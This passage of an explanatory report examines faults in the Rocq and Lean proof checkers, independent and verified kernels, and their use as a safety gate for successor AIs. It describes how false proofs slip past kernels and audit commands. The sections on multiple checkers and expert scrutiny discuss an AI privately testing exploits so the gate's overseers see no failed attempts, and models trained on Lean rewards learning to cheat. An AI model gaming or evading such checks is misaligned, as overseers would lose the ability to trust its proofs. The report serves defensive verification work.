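The other fault affected every version before 9.2.0. A function could pass itself as an input to a second recursive function, which then called it on a value that was not smaller. As VulnCheck explains, the guard checker followed such calls through ordinary definitions but not through recursive ones. This allowed a statement equivalent to its own negation, like "this sentence is false".

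The seven proofs of False may come from fewer than seven separate mistakes in the code. In Rocq 9.2.0, released on 30 March, a single correction to the treatment of nested recursive functions closed three bug reports.

At the historical rate of about one critical bug a year, finding seven would have taken about seven years. Claude needed about ten hours of computing for each proof of False. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's ability, because it had hints from experts who had learned over many years where Rocq tends to fail. But anyone who wants to break a checker can read the same public bug list and consult the same kind of expert.

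The results are weaker evidence that Lean is sounder than Rocq, because the hints for Rocq were more precise. Lean's simpler treatment of recursion is a good reason to expect fewer faults, but a fair test would need equally good hints for both kernels. Although the count for Lean was zero, Kang and Kim report that later searches with OpenAI's models found soundness bugs in its official kernel.

### The August 2026 catalogue

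In August 2026, the security firm VulnCheck added a group of Rocq faults to the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. The group included the two credited to Stérin and three that version 9.2.0 had not fixed.

| Fault | Component | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks calls between nested functions | Guard checker | Fixed in 9.2.0 |
| Overlooks calls by a function passed as an input | Guard checker | Fixed in 9.2.0 |
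| Loses track of which values are smaller after a type is rewritten | Guard checker | Fix proposed but not merged |
| Stays off after a module closes | Universe checking | No fix available |
| Omits the fact that a proof was built with universe checking off | Audit command | Not fixed |

The type-rewriting fault resembles the older clashes with propositional extensionality. When a function rewrites its input using an equality between two types, it can corrupt the guard checker's record of which values count as smaller, and a second function then relies on that record. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72704*, the known exploit uses two axioms that follow from univalence, a principle that treats equivalent types as equal. These axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard checker.

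The other two unfixed faults also defeat the usual way of auditing a proof. Rocq's Print Assumptions command lists the axioms and unsafe settings a theorem depends on. The kernel accepts any axiom the user declares, so a careful reviewer runs the command to check that nobody has slipped in a convenient one.

Rocq lets a user switch off universe checking inside a module, and it should switch the check back on when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a bug in which Rocq restores its main setting, but a separate copy in another part of the kernel stays off. Rocq then reports that universe checking is on, while the kernel still accepts definitions that it should reject. This allows a proof of False using Hurkens' paradox, a compact version of the paradox about self-containing types, and Print Assumptions lists no assumptions for that proof.

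In the remaining case, the kernel skips universe checking as the user asked, but the audit command, Print Assumptions, fails to report it. A module can prove False with universe checking switched off and export the result. If Rocq copies that result directly into another file, it drops the record of how the module proved it. Print Assumptions then reports no assumptions, but coqchk rejects the compiled file, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*. A gate that relied on Print Assumptions would let the false proof through unless it also ran coqchk.

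Jason Gross had found this fault years earlier, and the developers' own list already included it as unfixed, with a moderate risk for anyone who did not use coqchk. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* also says it is safer to run coqchk, because Print Assumptions can be unreliable when modules are involved.

VulnCheck scored all five faults 6.8 out of 10, which is medium severity. The score also covers data leaks and loss of availability, which these faults don't cause. They only allow false results, but that is the worst kind of failure for a safety gate.

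### Isabelle and the problem with counting

In January 2026, Paulson, who created Isabelle, counted about one error per decade in it. By that count, Isabelle appears at least ten times as reliable as Rocq. Part of the difference is probably real, because Isabelle lacks two of Rocq's main sources of errors: its usual logic has no hierarchy of universes, and its kernel has no guard checker.

But the counts also depend on how many people use a system, how hard they look for faults and what they decide to record. One developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, found or helped to find 13 of the 55 bugs on Rocq's list. If Gilbert had worked on something else, the list would probably be shorter, but Rocq would be no safer. The list also includes crashes and misleading audit commands, so counting only proofs of False would lower Rocq's rate. A broader count for Isabelle might raise Isabelle's rate.

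A low rate of discovery is also compatible with very different numbers of hidden bugs. If a checker has one bug, and users have a 10% chance of finding it each year, the expected rate is one discovery a decade. The expected rate is the same for a checker with 100 bugs that each have a 0.1% chance of being found. The two would look alike for decades if only ordinary users tested them. If an AI search made each bug 100 times as easy to find, the second checker would start to yield about ten a year. We can't tell from historical counts which case Isabelle is closer to, but a search like Stérin's could provide some evidence.

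### Bugs met by accident and bugs found by searching

The fault with nested functions stayed in Rocq's releases from 2024 until March 2026. Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger it, because it requires two functions that call each other but never themselves, with an input that grows along the way. Even if they did, their theorem might well be true. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can try such combinations on purpose.

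A checker's good record with honest proofs is therefore limited evidence that it rejects false ones. Large libraries of correct mathematics test whether Rocq accepts valid proofs, and a checker that accepted everything would pass that test. People have to try to get false proofs past Rocq to find out whether it rejects them.

Honest users can also avoid risky features. Monniaux and Boulmé found that CompCert, a compiler verified in Rocq, never disables the guard checker and never directly calls the machine that does calculations in native code. A safety gate could require such habits and reject any proof that uses modules or nested recursive functions. That would have stopped at least three of the five faults in the August catalogue, but it would make some proofs longer or harder to write.

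Running coqchk as well adds protection, but it is not fully independent of the kernel. Several entries on the bug list affected both programs, including a universe bug that coqchk missed in every version the developers tested. coqchk does protect against corruption of the kernel's memory, because it runs separately and can recheck the compiled file afterwards. Rocq's kernel shares memory with the component that fills in details the user has left out. That component should not need to be trusted, but according to replies in the forum thread, a sufficiently strange input can make it corrupt the kernel's memory.

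However, in versions 8.10 to 8.18.1, a crafted compiled file could make coqchk run an attacker's code. A gate can refuse compiled files from outside and compile the source text itself. But if the source text can corrupt Rocq's memory, it could in principle make Rocq write the crafted file.

Each repair helps only until the next fault, and Rocq keeps changing. Version 9.2.0 combined 486 sets of changes. One fixed the nested-function faults, and another restored native-code calculation for users of a newer OCaml compiler, although the conversion machines have the longest record of bugs. Fixes also take time to reach users. The universe-checking fault was described publicly on 24 August, before a fix was available. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that Fedora, a version of Linux, delivered Rocq 9.3.0 with the fix on 6 October. For those six weeks, Fedora users had a version of Rocq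 that would accept a proof of False, and the public description explained how to produce one.

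## Lean: the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's main protection against faults in its kernel is that other programs can check the same proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defended this approach in March 2026 in the essay *Who Watches the Provers?* Lean can export a complete proof as a file, and anyone can write another kernel to check it. An attacker would therefore need a false proof that every independent kernel accepts.

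The best-known independent checkers were nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. Stérin's search that month had found ways to get false proofs past both, but not past the official kernel. In July, a single AI-assisted proof got past the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

### The events of July 2026

On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of definition, the kernel did not check for free variables, which are symbols that refer to something the definition never introduces, like "the number n above" when there is no n above. A metaprogram, which builds definitions and proofs and hands them to the kernel, could use this to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel and shared its memory. The release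 notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), point out that a malicious metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on the HOL4 project, published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Kumar's disproof, written with AI assistance, never used "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof.

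On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The disproof could conceivably have been correct, but no sound system can prove False, so the shorter proof removed any doubt that the mistake lay in Lean. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

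Kumar does not seem to have expected the disproof to fool people for long. According to the essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, it was a playful part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival checker that Kumar helped prove correct. Everyone who reviewed the disproof could find the cheat, and so could Claude.

### The parameter that disappeared

Lean users define a type of data by listing the ways to construct it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. A tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition of a tree is *nested*, because the type being defined appears inside another type. To handle nesting, the kernel makes a version of the list type just for trees, defines trees and this version together, and translates the resulting rules back to the original definition.

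The fault involved *phantom* parameters, which a type takes but never uses in its contents. Suppose a "tagged list" takes a type of item and a tag, but the two ways to construct one mention only the items. Someone defines a tree as a node that holds a tagged list of trees, with some expression X as the tag. When the kernel makes its special version of the tagged list, it writes "tree" wherever the original mentions an item. X disappears because the original never mentions the tag. The kernel then checked the special version without checking X.

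In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. If the kernel doesn't check an expression's type, it may skip a step in a proof. The unchecked expression could be nonsense, such as a function applied to the wrong kind of input, and an attacker could use it to prove False. The fix makes the kernel check such expressions. De Moura describes the fault as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic.

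Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it. The *elaborator*, which turns what users type into definitions for the kernel, checks the tag and reports an error. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

After the bug became public, some people suggested restricting metaprograms so that nobody could express this attack. De Moura calls the idea misguided. Lean's design treats everything that constructs a proof as untrusted, and an attacker can bypass the elaborator anyway by writing a compiled file directly or altering memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions without relying on the elaborator. The same principle is right for a successor AI, because nobody could be sure they had restricted every tool it might use to write its proof.

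### Why other checkers accepted the same proof

nanoda did check the tag, but the old version had an unrelated fault. A *projection* is an expression that extracts one part of a larger object, such as the first number in a pair, and it names the type of the object. nanoda did not check that name. Kumar's proof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel did not look.

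Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and the corrected version came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both faults were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If the model did use Chen's report, publishing details of a repaired fault in one checker helped it attack users who had not yet updated.

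lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's method for handling these types. The paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents the checker as an independent reimplementation, but grants that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. Carneiro was also working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, which did not yet cover this part. De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the fault.

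It's usually difficult to fool two kernels whose faults are unrelated. An attacker can't put one exploit for each kernel in the same file, because each kernel would reject the exploit meant for the other. The phantom-parameter fault made this much easier. The official kernel would accept anything in the place it ignored, so it added no protection there, and the attacker only had to find something that fooled nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that proofs can combine this bug with unrelated ones in an external checker.

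### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel. By 1 August, this had led to six corrections. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed mistakes with no known effect on soundness. nanoda caught all of the mistakes. This was good evidence for using a second checker, even though one had accepted the false Collatz proof only days earlier.

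De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, and version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits Selsam and OpenAI's internal models with finding three more ways to prove False. One came from a fault in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while the kernel runs, and the other two came from faults in the kernel itself.

One of the kernel faults came from a shortcut for comparing expressions. Lean's kernel, like Rocq's, often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same result. Its test never equates expressions that differ, but it sometimes fails to equate two that are equal. For example, it might equate a with b and b with c, but not a with c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had compared a with b and b with c, all three were in one group, so it would accept a and c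 as equal, which it would not have done without those earlier comparisons.

The "yes" was correct, but the kernel could then give different results for the same comparison at different times. A carefully designed input exploited this to create an induction rule whose type did not match how the kernel computed with it, and then proved False. An OpenAI agent found two separate exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores each pair of expressions separately, so the order of the comparisons no longer matters.

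The remaining kernel fault made it possible to extract information from a proof when Lean should have kept it hidden. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. But one proof that "some whole number is less than 2" might use 0 as its example, and another might use 1. If a program could extract the example from each proof, equal proofs would give different numbers, and it would follow that 0 = 1. The kernel has a check that is supposed to prevent this, but when it failed to determine whether an expression was a statement, it treated the expression as a non-statement and skipped the check. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, and this time neither kernel had to be an old version.

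The checkers therefore differed in which faults they could catch:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Current version not affected, older version fooled by a second fault | Affected |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Information extracted from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed not affected |

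After the Collatz episode, it would have been sensible to choose nanoda over lean4lean as a second checker, but lean4lean would probably have been the better choice for the last fault in the table.

As with Rocq, we can't infer from the number of faults found so far how many remain. According to *Lean4Lean*, ordinary tests are especially weak at finding soundness bugs, because these tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. AI searches may reach many of those cases, but when a search finds nothing, a later model may still find a bug it missed.

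### What a second checker is worth

Suppose two checkers each accept 1% of false proofs, and their failures are independent. The chance that both accept a given false proof is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A third independent checker with the same error rate would reduce the chance that all three accept it to one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified system that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs,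 about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent.

Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones. Nested types may be a similarly hard case for proof checkers. A shared specification can also mislead everyone who works from it, and much of Lean's specification has been the official kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* criticizes Lean's type theory for being partly defined by "whatever the kernel accepts".

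Knight and Leveson used random inputs, but an AI that wants a false proof accepted would choose its input. The failure rates of the two kernels matter much less in that case than whether any single file can fool both. If two kernels each contain five exploitable faults, there are 25 ways to pair a fault in one with a fault in the other. If each pair independently has a 4% chance of working together in one file, the chance that at least one pair does is 64%. A third kernel with five faults gives 125 combinations. If each independently has a 0.16% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

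These figures are invented, but they show why an extra checker can be valuable even though it gives far less protection than multiplying failure rates would suggest. Repairing faults can also help more than adding a kernel. With two kernels that had only one fault each, the chance of a working combination would be 4%, compared with 18% for three kernels with five faults each.

Lean's kernels are public, so an AI could also test false proofs on its own copies of them and submit one only after every kernel had accepted it. The people running the safety gate would see no failed attempts to warn them. They could delay this kind of attack by including a checker that the AI had never seen, but they would have to keep it secret from every generation and could not benefit from public efforts to find its faults.

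A safety gate should at least require every checker to accept a proof, and should treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate, even though this would sometimes delay a safe successor.

### Separate processes and "lake check"

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes but are attempts at a valid proof, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This determines how to check them without accusing AI of malice, and it is the right default for a successor's proof.

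Importing a malicious Lean file can be dangerous before the kernel checks anything. Metaprograms can change what the word "theorem" does in a file, run arbitrary code and write to the disk. For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a tool called *comparator*. The user supplies a trusted file stating the theorem to be proved. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported theorem with the trusted one and has a kernel check the proof in a process that never runs the untrusted code.

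This separation would have prevented several of the summer's attacks. Together, Hulin, Kumar and Selsam found six confirmed or possible soundness bugs that the developers had fixed by version 4.33.0. According to the release notes, four could not affect a proof checked through comparator. The other two could, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The Collatz fault was one of those two, because exporting a bad definition as data does not correct it.

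Lean 4.35.0 made this kind of checking easier with the command "lake check", which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The option "--paranoid" also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, whose algorithms have machine-checked proofs. Another variant of the official kernel stops if it detects memory corruption, rather than risking a wrong result.

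AI-written proofs could be too large to check this thoroughly in practice. De Moura cites a proof of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says external kernels cannot yet handle projects of that size. They need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed. Rechecking only the changes would save a lot of work over a long chain of successors, but people would then rely on earlier checks by kernels that might since have been found faulty.

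Many people don't yet run the available checks. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October included Lean code for about 45% of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that AI-generated Lean code needs additional tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had systematically run them on this release. A gate for successor AIs would have to require these tests.

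### How much belongs in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) instead concludes from the Collatz episode that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, the kernel contains a few basic principles, and everything else has to be derived from them. To define a recursive function, for example, Isabelle first proves that a function with the required properties exists. Bugs in the software that constructs this proof should not lead to a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Lean's kernel accepts general definitions of types as a basic feature, so a mistake in the code that handles them can be enough to prove False.

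The summer's bugs support Paulson. Besides the phantom-parameter fault, the developers fixed a name clash in the kernel's translation of nested types and added several new checks on type definitions. Breitner's own work also suggests that Lean does not need so much in its kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that can construct any type definition Lean allows from a few basic types and prove that the construction follows the expected rules. The tool also catches both of the exploits based on the order of comparisons.

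Paulson is less convincing about independent checkers. Paulson compares storing complete proofs for them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But de Moura had already described one from 2022, and two days after Paulson's essay reported that nanoda caught all of the mistakes Selsam had found. An AI found those mistakes and nanoda then rejected the bad inputs, but a safety gate only needs to reject them.

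Exported proofs also separate the kernel from the code that wrote the proof, which de Moura considers one of their main advantages. Paulson prefers a design in which the programming language protects the kernel from other code in the same program. That works if the language and its runtime are reliable, but with an exported proof, people can run the final check on another machine. The two approaches are compatible, because a small kernel of the kind Paulson wants could also check exported proofs in a separate process.

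Thomas Hales, the mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, considers the reliability of Lean's underlying theory in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. A version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory if one adds a series of inaccessible cardinals, the very large infinities that Fallenstein and Kumar also needed. If this stronger set theory is consistent, so is the version of type theory that Werner translated. Hales takes this as some reassurance for mathematicians used to set theory.

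This is a good reason to trust the logic, but none of the kernel faults from July to September required Lean's theory to be inconsistent. Hales also gives figures that show why people cannot compensate for a faulty checker by reading the proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

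### Whether experts would notice

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet between Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Max bets that, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds a flaw in it. The flaw could be an exploit or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

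Max expects AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and argues that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Max also wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were found because a model was already cheating in training, but there is no public evidence of this. Breitner wrote in December that no AI agent had yet been seen trying to exploit Lean without being asked, apart from publicity stunts designed to look that way. The shortage of examples is only mildly reassuring, because a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until someone detected the exploit.

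Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would catch a false proof quickly. An exploit usually has to do something odd, and Lean offers many ways to inspect the result. For instance, the bad definition in the Collatz proof causes an error if someone writes it as ordinary source code and runs it through the elaborator. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since AI can easily produce 100 million lines.

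The Collatz proof was also unusually likely to attract suspicion, because it appeared to settle a famous problem in a surprising way. By contrast, a successor's developers would be hoping for a proof that it is safe, and they might have commercial reasons to switch it on within hours. They could still automate some of Thomas's tests, such as writing out every definition as source code and investigating any that the elaborator rejects. But an AI that knew about these tests could search for an exploit that also passes them.

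## Proof checkers that were themselves proved correct

Bug hunts can find faults in a checker but can't rule out others. A proof that the checker never accepts a false theorem would cover every possible input. Researchers began with small kernels because a short program is easier to prove correct and people can also read it themselves.

### Small kernels

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and colleagues designed a proof assistant called LCF, in which only one core module can create a theorem. The module has a fixed set of functions. One might take the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. A mistake in the many thousands of lines that search for proofs therefore can't produce a false theorem, though it can waste time.

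John Harrison's HOL Light follows this design. Its kernel has about 400 lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The Python checker for Metamath that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is even shorter, at roughly 350 lines. Metamath needs so little code because it has essentially one rule, substituting expressions for the variables in an already proved statement.

Someone can read a program this short in a day and soon rewrite it in another language, but its small size makes proofs longer and checking slower. Lean's kernel can compute 123 × 456 in one step by calling a fast arithmetic library, but that library is then part of the trusted base. HOL Light has to derive the answer from the definitions of digits and multiplication, with many calls to its kernel. A Metamath proof file has to include every step of such a derivation.

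A short checker can still be wrong. For example, the statement "some y is different from x" is true, but substituting y for x gives "some y is different from y", which is false. Metamath prevents this by listing pairs of variables that must stay distinct, and a checker that did not enforce the list would accept a proof of False.

In HOL Light, the problem was in OCaml, the language Harrison wrote it in. Older versions of OCaml let programs change a piece of text in place. HOL Light stored the names of its constants as text, with T for true and F for false, so a program could obtain the genuine theorem T and then change the T to F without calling the kernel.

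New checkers, small or large, are now easy to write. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing one as achievable for "citizen scientists", and AI agents have made it easier still. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, listed 36 of them in late November 2026. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. An AI agent wrote one of the nine from start to finish, in a new programming language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but nobody had proved that claim, and the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

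### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis's doctoral thesis, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), describes Milawa, a system that can replace its own checker with a more powerful one. Milawa starts with a checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most primitive steps. Davis wanted Level 1 to be simple enough that people could read it and be satisfied that it was sound.

One of Level 1's rules, called cut, takes "A or B" and "not A, or C" and gives "B or C". Level 1 has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", but applying cut to "A or B" and the axiom "not A, or A" gives the same result. A higher-level checker can make the swap in a single step. Justifying that step only requires writing a function that turns any Level 1 proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A" by adding the axiom and the cut, and proving that the function always works.

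Each of the ten higher levels adds new kinds of proof step. Later levels can simplify expressions using known equations, and Level 11 works like a simplified version of ACL2, an automated prover that chipmakers use. Davis proved that whenever any level accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of that statement exists. This is the upgrade rule that avoids Löb's theorem, since no level has to show that what it proves is true.

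Davis used Level 11 to find these proofs before there was any reason to trust it. A program then translated them into lower-level proofs, so that Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on. Without this layering, the proofs would have been enormous. If each step stood for ten steps at the level below, translating a Level 11 proof to Level 1 would make it ten billion times as long.

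A safety gate could use an AI the way Davis used Level 11, to produce proofs that something simpler checks. But the upgrade rule has the gap described earlier, so Davis's argument depended on Milawa's logic proving only true statements about which proofs exist.

Magnus Myreen and Davis closed this gap in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014). They used HOL4, an unrelated proof assistant, to prove that Milawa's logic yields only true statements and that its 2,000-line kernel follows that logic. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so it can prove this without an extra axiom.

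They then extended the proof down to machine code. Milawa's kernel is a Lisp program, and they had already built a verified system for running Lisp, with about 7,500 lines of machine code. The system includes a compiler and memory management, and it successfully processed four gigabytes of Milawa proofs. The combined theorem is that when Milawa runs on this system, it prints only true statements. This covers faults in the software beneath the checker, like the one that undermined HOL Light, but the result still depends on the chip matching a mathematical description of the processor.

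### HOL Light and Candle

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison tried to verify HOL Light's kernel using HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem rules out doing this directly, so Harrison proved two related results. HOL Light can prove the consistency of a weaker version of its logic that omits the axiom that infinite sets exist. With an extra axiom about a very large infinity, it can also prove the consistency of its full logic. Both results concerned a simplified model of the kernel that left out definitions.

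*Candle* (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell, goes much further. Kumar later published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. A proof in HOL4 shows that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

HOL Light's users write their own programs to build proofs, and these programs run in the same process as the kernel. The proof about Candle therefore had to cover anything a user might type. It shows that no program in the system can obtain a theorem except through the kernel, which rules out tricks such as overwriting a letter. Paulson wants the programming language to protect the kernel in this way.

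HOL4 and Candle use the same logic, so HOL4 can't prove the whole result without an extra assumption. As in Fallenstein and Kumar's work, the theorem assumes a universe of sets large enough to serve as a model of that logic. This assumption is mathematical, so people can debate it without reading any code.

### MetaRocq and lean4lean

Rocq and Lean have richer logics and larger kernels, which makes them harder to verify. The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, has formalised most of Rocq's logic in Rocq. Its contributors also wrote a checker in Rocq and proved that it accepts a definition exactly when the formal rules allow it. They had to assume that every calculation in the logic eventually finishes. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq can't prove it about itself. They describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. That is an improvement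 for Rocq, because its theory has a much better record than its code.

However, the theorem leaves out some of the riskiest parts of the real kernel. It doesn't cover modules, and it assumes that the guard checker, which it treats as a black box, behaves correctly. Three of the five faults that VulnCheck catalogued in August 2026 were in the guard checker. Tan and Forster's work on an exact specification for the guard checker is a step towards removing that assumption.

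The oldest project of this kind for Lean is Carneiro's lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history. That record didn't last into Lean 4, whose kernel took over some jobs that Lean 3 had left to untrusted code, including the handling of nested types, where the Collatz fault was.

Carneiro wants to prove that Lean's theory is consistent and that lean4lean implements it. In October 2026, de Moura expected the work to be finished within a few months. In December, Breitner wrote that AI had reportedly completed the missing theory but nobody had published it yet.

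Running lean4lean is already useful. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it accepted no invalid proofs in the arena's tests, though it wrongly rejected seven valid ones. It took 20% more computing time than the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

### con-leche

Breitner thought the bugs of July 2026 were too urgent to wait for lean4lean. On 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report, he described a different design to Claude. This first design was for a *verifying* checker, which would produce a new proof on each run, whereas a *verified* checker has one proof that covers every run. Whenever the verifying checker simplified a Lean expression, it would also prove, in a small set theory with its own LCF-style kernel, that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. This would show little about the checker in general, but any proof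 it accepted would be sound.

The extra proofs took a lot of computation. To replace "add one to 3" with 4, for example, the checker must show in set theory that "add one" stands for a function and that 3 is one of its permitted inputs. Knowing that the whole expression stands for a number doesn't guarantee either. So the checker had to work out the types again before each such step, which Breitner calls a "certification tax". The prototype could handle a large part of Mathlib, but too slowly for everyday use, and Breitner abandoned it. The design might still suit a safety gate that checks one proof per generation, because such a gate could use a much slower checker than mathematicians can.

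Claude models, versions of Fable and Opus, then wrote a verified checker called con-leche and proved it consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. De Moura announced it on 15 October, eleven weeks after Breitner's first instructions for the abandoned design. It was the first Lean kernel with a complete consistency proof.

The theorem concerns *environments*. An environment is the list of definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted so far. Claude proved that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, based on one that Carneiro had worked out. Such a model rules out a proof of False in four steps:

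1. The model assigns a set to every type, and assigns each accepted definition or theorem a member of the set for its type.
2. In Lean, False is a type with no members, so the model assigns it the empty set.
3. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set.
4. The empty set has no members, so con-leche never accepts such a proof.

If the theorem holds for every environment, as de Moura describes it, con-leche must also reject an axiom such as 1 = 2, because it has no model. The official kernel accepts any axiom a user declares and leaves it to the user to notice a suspicious one. Automatic rejection would be useful in a safety gate, given that Rocq's audit command failed to report unsafe settings.

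### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean, like Rocq, has an endless series of universes, and the model needs a larger infinity for each one. Carneiro had shown earlier that Lean is consistent if, for every finite n, ordinary set theory is consistent with n inaccessible cardinals added. Lean can prove that this enlarged theory is consistent for any particular n, but not for all n at once, because that would prove Lean's own consistency. Mathematicians widely accept these cardinals, and a proof that uses only a few universes relies on only a few of them.

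A checker that rejected every theorem would also satisfy the consistency theorem, since it would never accept anything false. Tests are still useful for measuring how much con-leche accepts. On the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs and rejected 94 of the 97 invalid ones, including one built around an unused parameter in a nested type. It gave no verdict on the other nine. These included a large body of proofs for Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, so con-leche can't yet check some real verification projects. A gate would have to treat the lack of a verdict as a rejection, which is safe but inconvenient.

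Verification didn't make con-leche slow. Claude finished the proof before anyone ran the program, so the proof adds no work at run time, unlike the proofs in Breitner's first design. De Moura reported that con-leche executed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib and checked the library in about 100 seconds using eight threads. In the arena's later round, which measured a different version, con-leche used about half the computing time of the official kernel.

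Mathematicians soon relied on con-leche. According to Breitner, people used it to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November 2026. Thousands of mathematicians would have been interested in a mistake in that proof, and a verified checker let them rule out one important kind of mistake without reading the proof.

The theorem applies only to the version of con-leche that Claude proved correct. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the rules of Lean's kernel, and Breitner makes the matching changes to con-leche and repairs its proof. Repairing the proof should catch any new flaw that a change introduces. But every revision needs a new proof and a new check, so over a long chain of successors, trust in even a verified kernel is partly re-established rather than inherited.

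### The version in Rust

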